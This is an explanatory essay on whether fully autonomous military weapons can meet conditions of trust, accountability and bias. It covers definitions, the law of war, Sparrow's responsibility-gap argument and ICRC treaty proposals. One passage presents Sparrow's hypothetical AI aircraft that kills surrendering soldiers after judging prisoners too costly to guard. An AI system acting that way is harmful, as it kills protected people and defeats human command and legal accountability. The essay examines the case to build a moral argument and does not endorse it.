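# Trust, accountability and bias as preconditions for deploying fully autonomous military systems

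## What a fully autonomous military system is, and the three conditions set for using it

A fully autonomous military system is a machine that, once a person has activated it, completes its task with no human supervising each engagement, meaning each use of force against a target. Such machines are older than current artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, finds enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them without further orders. Better cameras, cheap processors and image-recognition software have since allowed weapons to search for more kinds of targets, and armed forces are reorganising to use these weapons. In autumn 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

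Three conditions recur in the debate over using fully autonomous military systems at full scale. The systems should deserve the trust that soldiers and commanders place in them, an identifiable person or body should answer for what the systems do, and their errors should not systematically harm the wrong people. How demanding these conditions are depends on the kind of system, and governments disagree on how to classify the systems.

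### The American categories

Much of the debate takes its vocabulary from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Gubrud (2015) credited this wording with removing arguments about free will and moral autonomy, since the only test is whether a person must act between activation and the strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the test stayed the same. The Harpy drone meets the definition because its user chooses where and when to launch it, and the drone then selects which radar to attack.

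An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The usual example is a warship's close-in weapon system, a radar-directed gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. It may still track objects, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target. One example is the Switchblade 600, an American drone that flies into its target and explodes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that earlier versions could chase a target after the data link failed, but a person had chosen that target.

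So the American directive classifies a weapon by whether the machine chooses the target, however much of the flying it does. A "specific target group" in the directive means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the extra approval by top officials that many autonomous ones do. Gubrud objected that this permits weapons intended to kill people.

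Unarmed vehicles and decision-support systems fall outside all of this. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, such as self-driving supply trucks, however autonomous they are, because they apply no force. Decision-support software recommends targets or actions, which a human accepts or rejects. An officer who approves each recommendation within seconds may add little judgment, but the system is still decision support because no strike happens without the officer's approval.

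The directive's glossary does not define "fully autonomous". Journalists and officials use the term loosely, sometimes for every autonomous weapon. In its narrower sense, it means that no human supervises individual engagements, so the warship's gun is not fully autonomous while the sailor is watching it.

### What is in use in December 2026

Defensive systems that fire automatically are the most established group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) surveyed them in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Typical targets are missiles, military radars and warships. Most of these systems operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. They are autonomous weapons under the American definition, but they become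 fully autonomous only if the supervision lapses. That could happen formally, through a change of mode, or in practice, if missiles arrive faster than anyone can follow.

Drones that finish an attack after losing their radio link are harder to classify. Because jamming cuts this link, manufacturers have added software that can complete the last stretch of an attack. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, used drones semi-autonomously. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their course and strike after losing the signal. A drone that loses contact and then searches for another target of the right type is fully autonomous, and Russia's V2U can reportedly do this. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ukrainian officials,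 and specialists who examined wreckage from Zaporizhzhia, attributed three civilian deaths there on 6 July 2026 to a drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system.

Outsiders often cannot determine which category a given strike belongs to. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. The same drone can also be used with or without full autonomy. Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* similarly criticizes the American categories because many weapons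 already in service fit more than one definition, depending on the mode in which they run. Its example is a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds.

Militaries also use AI that proposes targets, the best-known case being the US military's Maven Smart System. These definitions do not count such AI as a weapon. That distinction may soon be hard to maintain, since the company Scale AI already describes software agents that would plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and Just Security finds no clear place for them in the Pentagon's scheme.

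### Why states disagree on the definition

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons a future treaty would cover. A broad definition includes air defences that navies have relied on for decades. The ICRC's, which covers any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, also includes mines. A narrow definition can leave nothing to regulate. In 2011, for example, the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* argued that this came close to requiring a self-aware machine, which no state was likely to build.

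On 4 September 2026 a United Nations expert group meeting in Geneva adopted a common wording, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses phrase by phrase. The wording describes a combination of weapons and other components, "operating together", that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Nearly every part of it had been in dispute. An earlier draft named only selecting and engaging, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that "identify" was among the most debated points of the September 2025 session. Adding that verb narrows the class, because a weapon must now be capable of all three functions. Requiring loss of life narrows it further, whereas the American directive also covers non-lethal force.

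The phrase "capable of" broadens the group's definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said that what matters is what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. Under the American directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from senior review if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to function autonomously. An Altius drone whose operator approves every strike could therefore be a lethal autonomous weapon system under the group's definition but semi-autonomous under the directive.

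The two texts treat target groups similarly. The chair explained that a weapon falls outside the description if the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen the specific group, such as a formation they have identified, but not if they have set only a category. Neither text covers what happens next on a battlefield. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm launched against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for a wrong hit.

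It can also be unclear which parts of a network belong to the weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the same group, referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which tied each component to the working of the weapon. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser. EJIL: Talk! warns that sensors and analytical software might now count as parts of a weapon merely because they can feed data to one, and might then need their own legal review. Turkey joined the consensus on the basis that the description is without prejudice to future understandings, so the argument over wording will probably return.

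### The three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, regulates autonomous weapons under the same rules as any other weapon, mainly three rules on attacks.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature, while others become targets only through their use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops but returns to ordinary service before the strike. A sensor that matches shapes would give the same reading whether the bus was carrying troops or back in ordinary service.

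Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on how destroying the target would help the commander's plan at that moment. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies published between 2013 and 2023, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reported that there was no practical method for reproducing this assessment in software. Those studies predate today's AI models, but better image recognition alone would not solve this problem, because an image does not show a target's military value.

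The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

All three rules assume that a person judges the particular circumstances, and an autonomous weapon requires that judgment to be made earlier. Its user does not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when. The ICRC therefore concludes that commanders must be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. A commander can plausibly make that assessment for a munition that searches a stretch of open sea for warships for twenty minutes. If the munition searches a town for vehicles all afternoon, there are too many possible strikes for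 anyone to think through.

### Trust, accountability and bias

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a machine, while trustworthiness is how well the machine performs in the conditions of use. A crew can trust a drone that often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, or refuse to use one that outperforms every human observer in the unit. The condition is warranted trust, meaning reliance that matches performance. It must be judged separately for each setting, because a system that deserves reliance over open water may not deserve it over a city. Cools and Maathuis add that people who see the machine as a tool need only reliability and predictability from it, while those who see it as a moral agent ask for more.

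Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an act and bear its consequences, through blame, punishment or reparation. It includes moral responsibility and legal liability. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which normally requires that they knew, or should have known, what might happen and had some control over it. Legal liability concerns what consequences the law imposes, and on whom. A state can owe a bereaved family compensation for an unlawful strike even when no individual soldier was at fault, so the family may have no one to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone should answer but no one can fairly be held responsible.

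Algorithmic bias is systematic error in a system's outputs that affects some groups, places or objects more than others. Average accuracy can hide it. For example, software might check 900 civilian cars and 100 civilian pickup trucks, and mistake 1 per cent of the cars and 20 per cent of the pickups for military vehicles. Its overall error rate would be only 2.9 per cent, but people in the pickups would face twenty times the risk of having their vehicle misidentified.

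Automation bias is a human fault, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. The opposite tendency, rejecting the output when it is right, is algorithm aversion. Cools and Maathuis call both "automation bias", but the distinction is useful because training that corrects one may worsen the other. Human and machine faults can also compound. For example, software flags pickups too often, and an operator who has stopped checking its output approves the strikes.

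Treating these three conditions as preconditions means that a system that fails any of them must not be deployed, whatever its military benefit. An investigation or compensation afterwards cannot make up for the failure. Some existing policies already work this way. In 2023 the UN expert group concluded that states must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The American directive does not allow a system that fails its senior review to go forward, although it bans no type of weapon, as Lawfare points out in correcting a widespread misreading.

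The directive calls for designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and expressly does not require the lowest possible risk. It commits the department to "deliberate steps" on bias but sets no maximum error rate. It also states that personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use, but this does not show that blaming them would be fair.

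Three positions have formed around these conditions. Advocates of prohibition argue that no safeguard would make using a fully autonomous weapon acceptable, because no one could fairly be held responsible for what it does. Others would allow deployment only within agreed limits. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest. More than 70 states support the Geneva text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A third group, which includes Russia and the United States, considers existing law sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026. The three groups disagree about whether people rely on such machines to the right degree, what testing can prove about them, who is responsible for an unlawful attack, whether developers can find and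 reduce bias before deployment, and whether reviews survive the pressure of war.

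## The case for prohibition: no one could fairly be held responsible

Advocates of prohibition believe that fully autonomous weapons cannot meet the accountability condition, however well engineers build them. Their central argument combines a philosophical paper by Andreas Matthias on learning machines with one by Robert Sparrow on autonomous weapons.

### Machines that learn

The maker or user of a machine is ordinarily responsible for the harm it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) traced this practice to the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. The maker passes control to the user through an operating manual that states what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible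 if the candle explodes.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and steers by those records. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no such command, and the programmer can say that the software was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Some machines, such as the lifts in certain office towers, also learn by trial and error. They have to make mistakes to improve, so an error in service need not mean that anyone built them badly. Neural networks make responsibility even harder to assign, because they store what they have learned in the strengths of their many connections, and engineers can test how a network responds but cannot look up what it has learned.

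Matthias traced the responsibility gap to this loss of control. He did not want to ban such machines, because he thought society could no longer do without them. A case for prohibition therefore also needs the claim that armies must not kill people under these conditions.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, supplied that claim. He imagined an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has calculated, perhaps, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should stand trial instead. His argument has six premises:

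1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is fair to hold people responsible for a death only if they had enough control over what caused it.
3. The programmers of a fully autonomous weapon do not control whom it attacks.
4. The commander who orders its use does not control this either.
5. The weapon cannot bear responsibility itself, because no one can punish it.
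6. There is no other candidate.

If all six premises are true, armies may not use fully autonomous weapons. Sparrow did not state the sixth, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Sparrow based the opening premise on respect for the enemy. He wrote that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if no one can identify the criminals. Sparrow accepted that some deaths in war are accidents for which no one is to blame. But he objected to weapons that make this the usual outcome, and he counted anti-personnel mines among them.

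Sparrow gave two reasons for not holding the programmers responsible. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle has accepted the risk. And if the weapon learns from its surroundings, it may do things that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He argued that blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

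The commander was a harder case for Sparrow. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow conceded that the same rule would apply if autonomy were just another source of unpredictability. But he thought that an autonomous weapon, unlike a stray shell, picks its own target, and that the officer's orders influence the choice without determining it. The more the machine really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. "At some point" it becomes unfair altogether, but Sparrow did not say where that point lies.

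The machine itself could be held responsible only if punishing it could be appropriate, and punishment requires a subject that can suffer. An army could restrain or destroy a guilty robot, but Sparrow would count this as punishment only if people who then learned that the robot was innocent would feel they had seriously wronged it. Such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare lives, which was the reason for building it.

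Sparrow expected autonomous weapons to resemble child soldiers for the foreseeable future. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children understand too little to deserve punishment. An army could still hold the commander responsible for everything a robot does, but it would then risk punishing the commander for acts he or she could not control.

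Sparrow granted that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he predicted that armies would drop the requirement as combat sped up and enemies attacked the radio links that human approval depends on. Jamming in Ukraine has since pushed drone makers toward drones that can attack without human approval.

### The campaign's version

Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, has made a more practical form of the argument for over a decade. Its researcher Bonnie Docherty said that a lack of accountability would mean "no deterrence of future crimes, no retribution for victims" and no public condemnation of those at fault (Common Dreams, 2015). Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that there are obstacles to convicting operators for "the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand", and that programmers and developers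 would be difficult to sue.

This version requires only ordinary unpredictability, not a machine that acts for reasons of its own, so it can apply to weapons that armies already have. Sparrow did not extend his version to such weapons, writing in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

The campaign's remedy is human control. On 4 March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group in Geneva that no one can meaningfully answer for a weapon unless humans have meaningful control over it. Docherty's statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), was more detailed. She wanted the draft text to keep its limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements, and its requirement that only a human can change the targets.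 She also asked for the prohibitions to cover systems that target people. On 12 November Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies".

These demands would not ban every autonomous weapon. A drone that targets only radars, within a set area and time, could meet them. The campaigners therefore accept that a commander can be responsible for an autonomous weapon if the limits on it are tight enough. They differ from supporters of regulation mainly over how tight the limits must be and whether autonomous weapons may ever target people.

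### Dignity and opacity

Prohibitionists also argue that it is wrong for a machine to kill a person even when the target is lawful and someone can answer for the death. Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016, made this case in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that a human being should deliberate before taking a life and bear the burden of having taken it, and that a machine cannot do this because a life has no value to it.

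The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules that a machine could follow, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing, according to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which criticises them. Stop Killer Robots campaigns against "digital dehumanisation", by which it means technology reducing the value placed on people. Docherty's 2025 report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic assessed autonomous weapons against six human rights principles, including dignity, Common Dreams reported.

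The dignity argument faces an obvious difficulty, which is that an artillery shell does not value life either. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) admitted that the strongest version of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If soldiers kill by means of the robot, whether its use is disrespectful depends on convention. He still favoured a prohibition. On either view, the argument is stronger against a drone that searches for people than against one that searches for radars. Someone has also usually considered the particular target of a shell, whereas the user of a fully autonomous weapon may have considered only a category of targets.

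The remaining argument is about opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, argues in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* that opacity makes it harder to predict what a weapon will do and to account for what it did. The organisation proposes a legal requirement that weapons be explicable, which would rule out some designs.

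*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains why autonomy makes opacity more dangerous. Suppose that software wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a guard decides what happens next, he can look at the video, see that the man has no weapon and do nothing. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon may kill the man. Users cannot easily prevent such errors by restricting where they send the weapon, because they may not know which errors are possible.

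### Whether the commander has already taken the risk

The most direct reply to Sparrow is that commanders become responsible by choosing to deploy an autonomous system. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argued that people who choose to delegate a task to such a system remain responsible even though they later lose control of it. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, reached a similar conclusion about systems that extend a human's will instead of replacing it.

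Suppose trials find that a munition hits a civilian vehicle once in every 200 strikes. A commander who orders 400 strikes should expect about two such hits and cannot claim they were unforeseeable. If no one has measured the error rate in the conditions of use, ordering the strikes anyway is reckless. In both cases the commander can fairly be held responsible. That would not be true if the commander had good evidence that the weapon was safe and it then failed in a way that no one could reasonably have foreseen.

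The commander seems to be responsible for the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. If Ukrainian officials are right that the drone carried an experimental autonomous targeting system, whoever sent it towards a city took an obvious risk with other people's lives. A court may never try anyone for it, but that would be a failure of enforcement, not a responsibility gap.

Prohibitionists answer that being responsible for a risk is not the same as being responsible for a killing. In Sparrow's example, the officer accepted a chance of error, while the surrendering soldiers suffered what amounts to an execution. Blaming the officer for recklessness seems too little. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that this reasoning rests on an "anthropomorphic mistake". The mistake is to assume that when a machine kills, someone must deserve as much blame as a human killer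 would. They think a machine is better compared to a young child, and people do not think that any blame is missing when a young child does harm.

Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers supports prohibition, since it is wrong to send children into battle partly because they cannot be held responsible for what they do. But international law makes it a crime to recruit children under fifteen, so the adults who sent them are liable at least for that.

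Sparrow's distinction between the robot and the shell also has a problem. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that his account is incoherent, because he holds that the machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Wood and Rebera likewise say that machines carry out processes and do not decide or choose. This seems right for the weapons in use today. A drone that matches camera images against a model of a tank has no reasons, in Sparrow's sense, for its selection. If so, the machine's "choice" cannot relieve the officer of responsibility, and the officer's only remaining excuse is that the machine is unpredictable.

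Unpredictability is a matter of degree, and prohibitionists can argue that opaque systems are highly unpredictable. An artillery officer knows roughly how shells go astray, whereas the user of an image-recognition system may know that it errs once in 200 strikes without knowing whether it will mistakenly hit ambulances, school buses or rubbish heaps. Wood and Rebera answer that well-trained officers with a minimum of knowledge about a system can still judge when not to use it. Such judgment helps with the decision to launch, but not with anything that happens afterwards. They also describe judgment as a finite resource, which is a reason to doubt that an officer who launches hundreds of drones a day will keep judging well.

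### Whether responsibility is spread among many people

Sparrow considered only whether programmers, commanders or machines could be held responsible. Many other people contribute to an autonomous weapon, including those who test it, buy it, approve it and write the rules for its use. Schulzke argued in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command already distributes responsibility, so there is no need to find a single culprit. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe this kind of blame as indirect. Someone who sabotages a car can be to blame for the crash without being there, and negligent engineers can likewise be to blame for deaths in a war.

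This reply seriously weakens the premise that no one else could fairly be held responsible. It also weakens Sparrow's case for excusing the programmers, which he limited to those who had not been negligent. His argument that the machine cannot be held responsible has held up better. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* looks for grounds to punish robots, but destroying a drone would give a bereaved family very little of what they are owed.

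Prohibitionists reply that when responsibility is divided among enough people, there may be no one to blame. For example, a tester might skip a few night trials, a buyer might accept the results and a staff officer might slightly enlarge the search area. Each lapse is minor, but together they could cause a family's death. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recognise the same pattern in companies, where a serious wrong can result from faults too small to blame anyone for. One solution is to hold the institution responsible as a whole. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) supports this kind of collective responsibility but would still prohibit weapons that no human supervises. Someone can therefore accept that responsibility can be shared and still reject fully autonomous weapons.

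Sometimes the problem is a lack of evidence. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes separating cases in which people cannot establish who is responsible from cases in which the machine's control is inadequate. Armies could address a lack of evidence by recording which version of the software a weapon ran, what its sensors detected and who approved the search area. If investigators can recover these records after an attack, they can identify the small lapses in the example above and the people who could have corrected them.

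### Whether the real defect is lost control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that when a machine does harm, either the harm is blameless or someone is indirectly to blame. They see the real problem as a "control gap", which exists when a machine has less control over its behaviour than it needs to keep the risk to others morally acceptable. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver dazzled by the sun does not, even if the accident is just as bad.

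Their 2024 paper also argues that the definition of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. The definition requires that blame is fitting and that no one can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, someone can be blamed.

Sparrow can avoid this objection by arguing that an army must ensure, before it uses a weapon, that someone will be answerable for the deaths. If no one will be, the army should not use the weapon. This avoids the contradiction because the duty applies while the army can still comply with it, and Sparrow does not have to say that blame is fitting after the robot has killed the prisoners.

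Critics' claim that some harms are blameless is harder for prohibitionists to answer. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that make them typical. He therefore needs evidence about how often a given weapon causes deaths that no one could have foreseen or prevented. Prohibitionists can instead appeal to what victims are owed. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, starts from the idea, which she finds in many religions and cultures, that people who kill owe other people a reckoning. Telling a family that their child's death fell within an acceptable level of risk hardly meets that obligation, particularly if the army that took the risk also decided what was acceptable.

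The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks believe that the people who make, regulate and deploy machines have a duty to close control gaps, for example through safety engineering or human control. If those people cannot close the gap in a particular weapon, it should stay out of service, which is also what the campaigners want. The disagreement is about weapons whose risks are low but whose remaining errors no one can explain. The control-gap view would permit these weapons, but Sparrow would object if the unexplained errors accounted for most of the wrongful deaths.

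### Whether someone can accept responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war, but they reject his assumption that only a person with control can be responsible. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing, such as a general or a minister, sign a "blank check" accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the weapons do. Reed's related proposal of imputed accountability would hold people or institutions to account for acts they did not commit themselves, much as managers can be liable for accidents at work if they neglected the safety rules.

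The usual objection to having someone sign to accept responsibility is that it creates a scapegoat. Sparrow had already rejected punishing officers for what they could not control, and consent only partly removes the unfairness. A junior officer who signs because a superior expects it has hardly consented. A minister who signs freely has less to complain about, but if the minister took every reasonable precaution, imprisonment would still punish someone who did nothing wrong. The relatives of a person killed would also still have no explanation of why that person died.

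The proposal is more convincing as a way to make powerful people careful. A general who would lose their career over a wrongful strike has a reason to ask for better trials and a smaller search area. If no one senior will sign, that is evidence of how much the army trusts the weapon. This works only if the signatory has the authority to refuse deployment, which also gives them some control, so they are no longer purely a scapegoat. Reed herself thinks states are unlikely to agree on how to impute accountability.

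### The premise that matters most

The argument depends most on the claim that commanders lack enough control to be held responsible. Few of Sparrow's critics would hold the machine responsible, and many share his view that someone must answer for deaths in war. If commanders normally have enough control when they decide to launch, they can fairly be held responsible, and the argument fails whether or not the programmers can be too.

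Whether they do is largely a factual matter, and the answer will differ between weapons. The argument is weaker if a weapon's software stays fixed after testing, if its error rate in trials matches its error rate in battle, and if its errors are of known kinds. It is weaker still if commanders can confine the weapon to a small area and a short time, and if investigators can reconstruct a strike from its records. A munition targeting warships at sea could meet all of these conditions. They are much harder to meet over a town, especially if the manufacturer recently updated the software, so the argument remains mostly as strong there. The dignity argument does not depend on these facts, because someone who accepts it would object to even a perfectly predictable weapon if it targeted people.

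## The case for deployment only within agreed limits

Even campaigners for prohibition would allow an autonomous weapon that attacks only radars, within a set area and time. Supporters of regulation think more weapons could be allowed. They believe some fully autonomous systems can meet the conditions on trust, accountability and bias, as long as states agree on limits beforehand and armies deploy the systems only within those limits.

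### Why the limits should come first

A sergeant can remove one soldier who mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, but when image-recognition software makes that mistake, every drone running it does too, perhaps on the same morning. An army that launches 500 such drones over farmland could repeat the error dozens of times before anyone has read a report on the first strike.

If a fully autonomous munition strikes the wrong target, the army that launched it may receive no report of the mistake from the weapon itself. The munition destroys its own camera when it explodes, and jamming may already have cut its radio link. The army then hears of the mistake from journalists, victims' relatives or the enemy, and it has reasons to disbelieve all of them. An operator who approves each strike, by contrast, can notice that something looks wrong and hold back the next one.

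Supporters of prior limits want faults in autonomous weapons to be found on a test range. Makers of cars and kitchen appliances often discover faults through accidents and then recall the product, but an army that learns about its weapons this way learns from deaths, which payment cannot reverse. Engineers can correct a known software fault across a whole fleet overnight, while retraining 500 soldiers takes months, but someone has to find the fault first.

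So far this is only a reason for each army to be careful on its own. The case for *agreed* limits is that an army setting its own limits is weighing a risk that falls mostly on another country's civilians, and that rival armies may interpret the same law more loosely. Austria's delegate warned of this danger, "a myriad of national approaches", at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

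Timing also matters because it becomes hard for armies to give up any of these weapons once they have bought tens of thousands of them and written their war plans around them. In a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, which the ICRC quoted in its working paper that month, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president urged states to act while there was "still a chance to set limits".

### Two tiers

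Most treaty proposals have two tiers, a ban on autonomous weapons that no one can use lawfully and restrictions on how armies use the rest. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the November 2026 conference in Geneva, described the task as working out "which weapons can be forbidden" under humanitarian law and which can only be regulated, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

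Much of the diplomatic dispute is about what a ban should add to existing law. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians in any setting is already illegal, because existing law prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons. A treaty that banned only such weapons would repeat that law. States could also ban weapons that a careful army might sometimes use lawfully, because misuse is too likely. They did this with anti-personnel mines in the Ottawa treaty of 1997, although an army can lay mines in a fenced and marked field where no civilian will step on them.

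### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC's version, first set out in 2021, goes beyond existing law. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would probably cover a weapon that keeps learning in the field, as Matthias's Mars vehicle did.

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. The clause it proposed in August 2026 covers any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a match. The quoted wording closely follows the Ottawa treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The clause would still let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank with its crew inside, because the profile describes the tank.

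The ICRC gave three reasons for this ban. It found it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation where such weapons would not put civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It expected police and border forces to acquire the weapons as well, although human rights law permits these forces to use force only as a last resort. It also pointed out that armed groups and criminals have obtained and misused other weapons of this sort.

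For the weapons that remain, the ICRC would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A person would have to select any target that is military only because of its use, purpose or location, such as a school that troops have occupied. The restriction lowers the risk but does not remove it, because a tank is still military by nature when its crew has climbed out to surrender.

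The ICRC's 2021 position would also have armies limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. They would use it only in certain situations, for example where no civilians are present, and a human would supervise it and be able to switch it off in time. The supervision requirement would exclude most fully autonomous systems in the strict sense, because someone would always be watching. A state could reject that requirement and still accept the other limits.

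### One loitering munition under these limits

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose one searches 90 square kilometres of farmland for two hours, looking for "military vehicles". Two civilian vehicles per square kilometre come into its view every hour, and its software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a military vehicle. If it meets no real target, it will inspect about 360 civilian vehicles (2 × 90 × 2), and the chance that it attacks one is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent.

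Now suppose the commander confines the same munition, running the same software, to six square kilometres around a junction where a reconnaissance drone has just seen an armoured column, and to 30 minutes. It will inspect about six civilian vehicles, and the chance of a wrongful attack falls to about 0.6 per cent. Supporters of regulation therefore regard limits on area and time as a form of human control that the commander exercises before launch. The commander can also find out what is in six square kilometres, including the farm, the clinic and the school bus route, which nobody can do properly for 90 square kilometres.

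A limit on target type would replace "military vehicles" with, for example, tanks and self-propelled guns. Few civilian vehicles resemble these, so the error rate should fall below one in 1,000. A limit on the setting would prohibit the launch if villagers had not yet left. A time limit would require the munition to land or disarm itself when the 30 minutes are over. Investigators could also check the strike against the limits in the written order.

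These limits reduce what the army can attack. A tank that leaves the area after ten minutes will escape unless an operator can pursue it with another drone. If the enemy fights from civilian pickup trucks, the munition will have almost nothing to attack.

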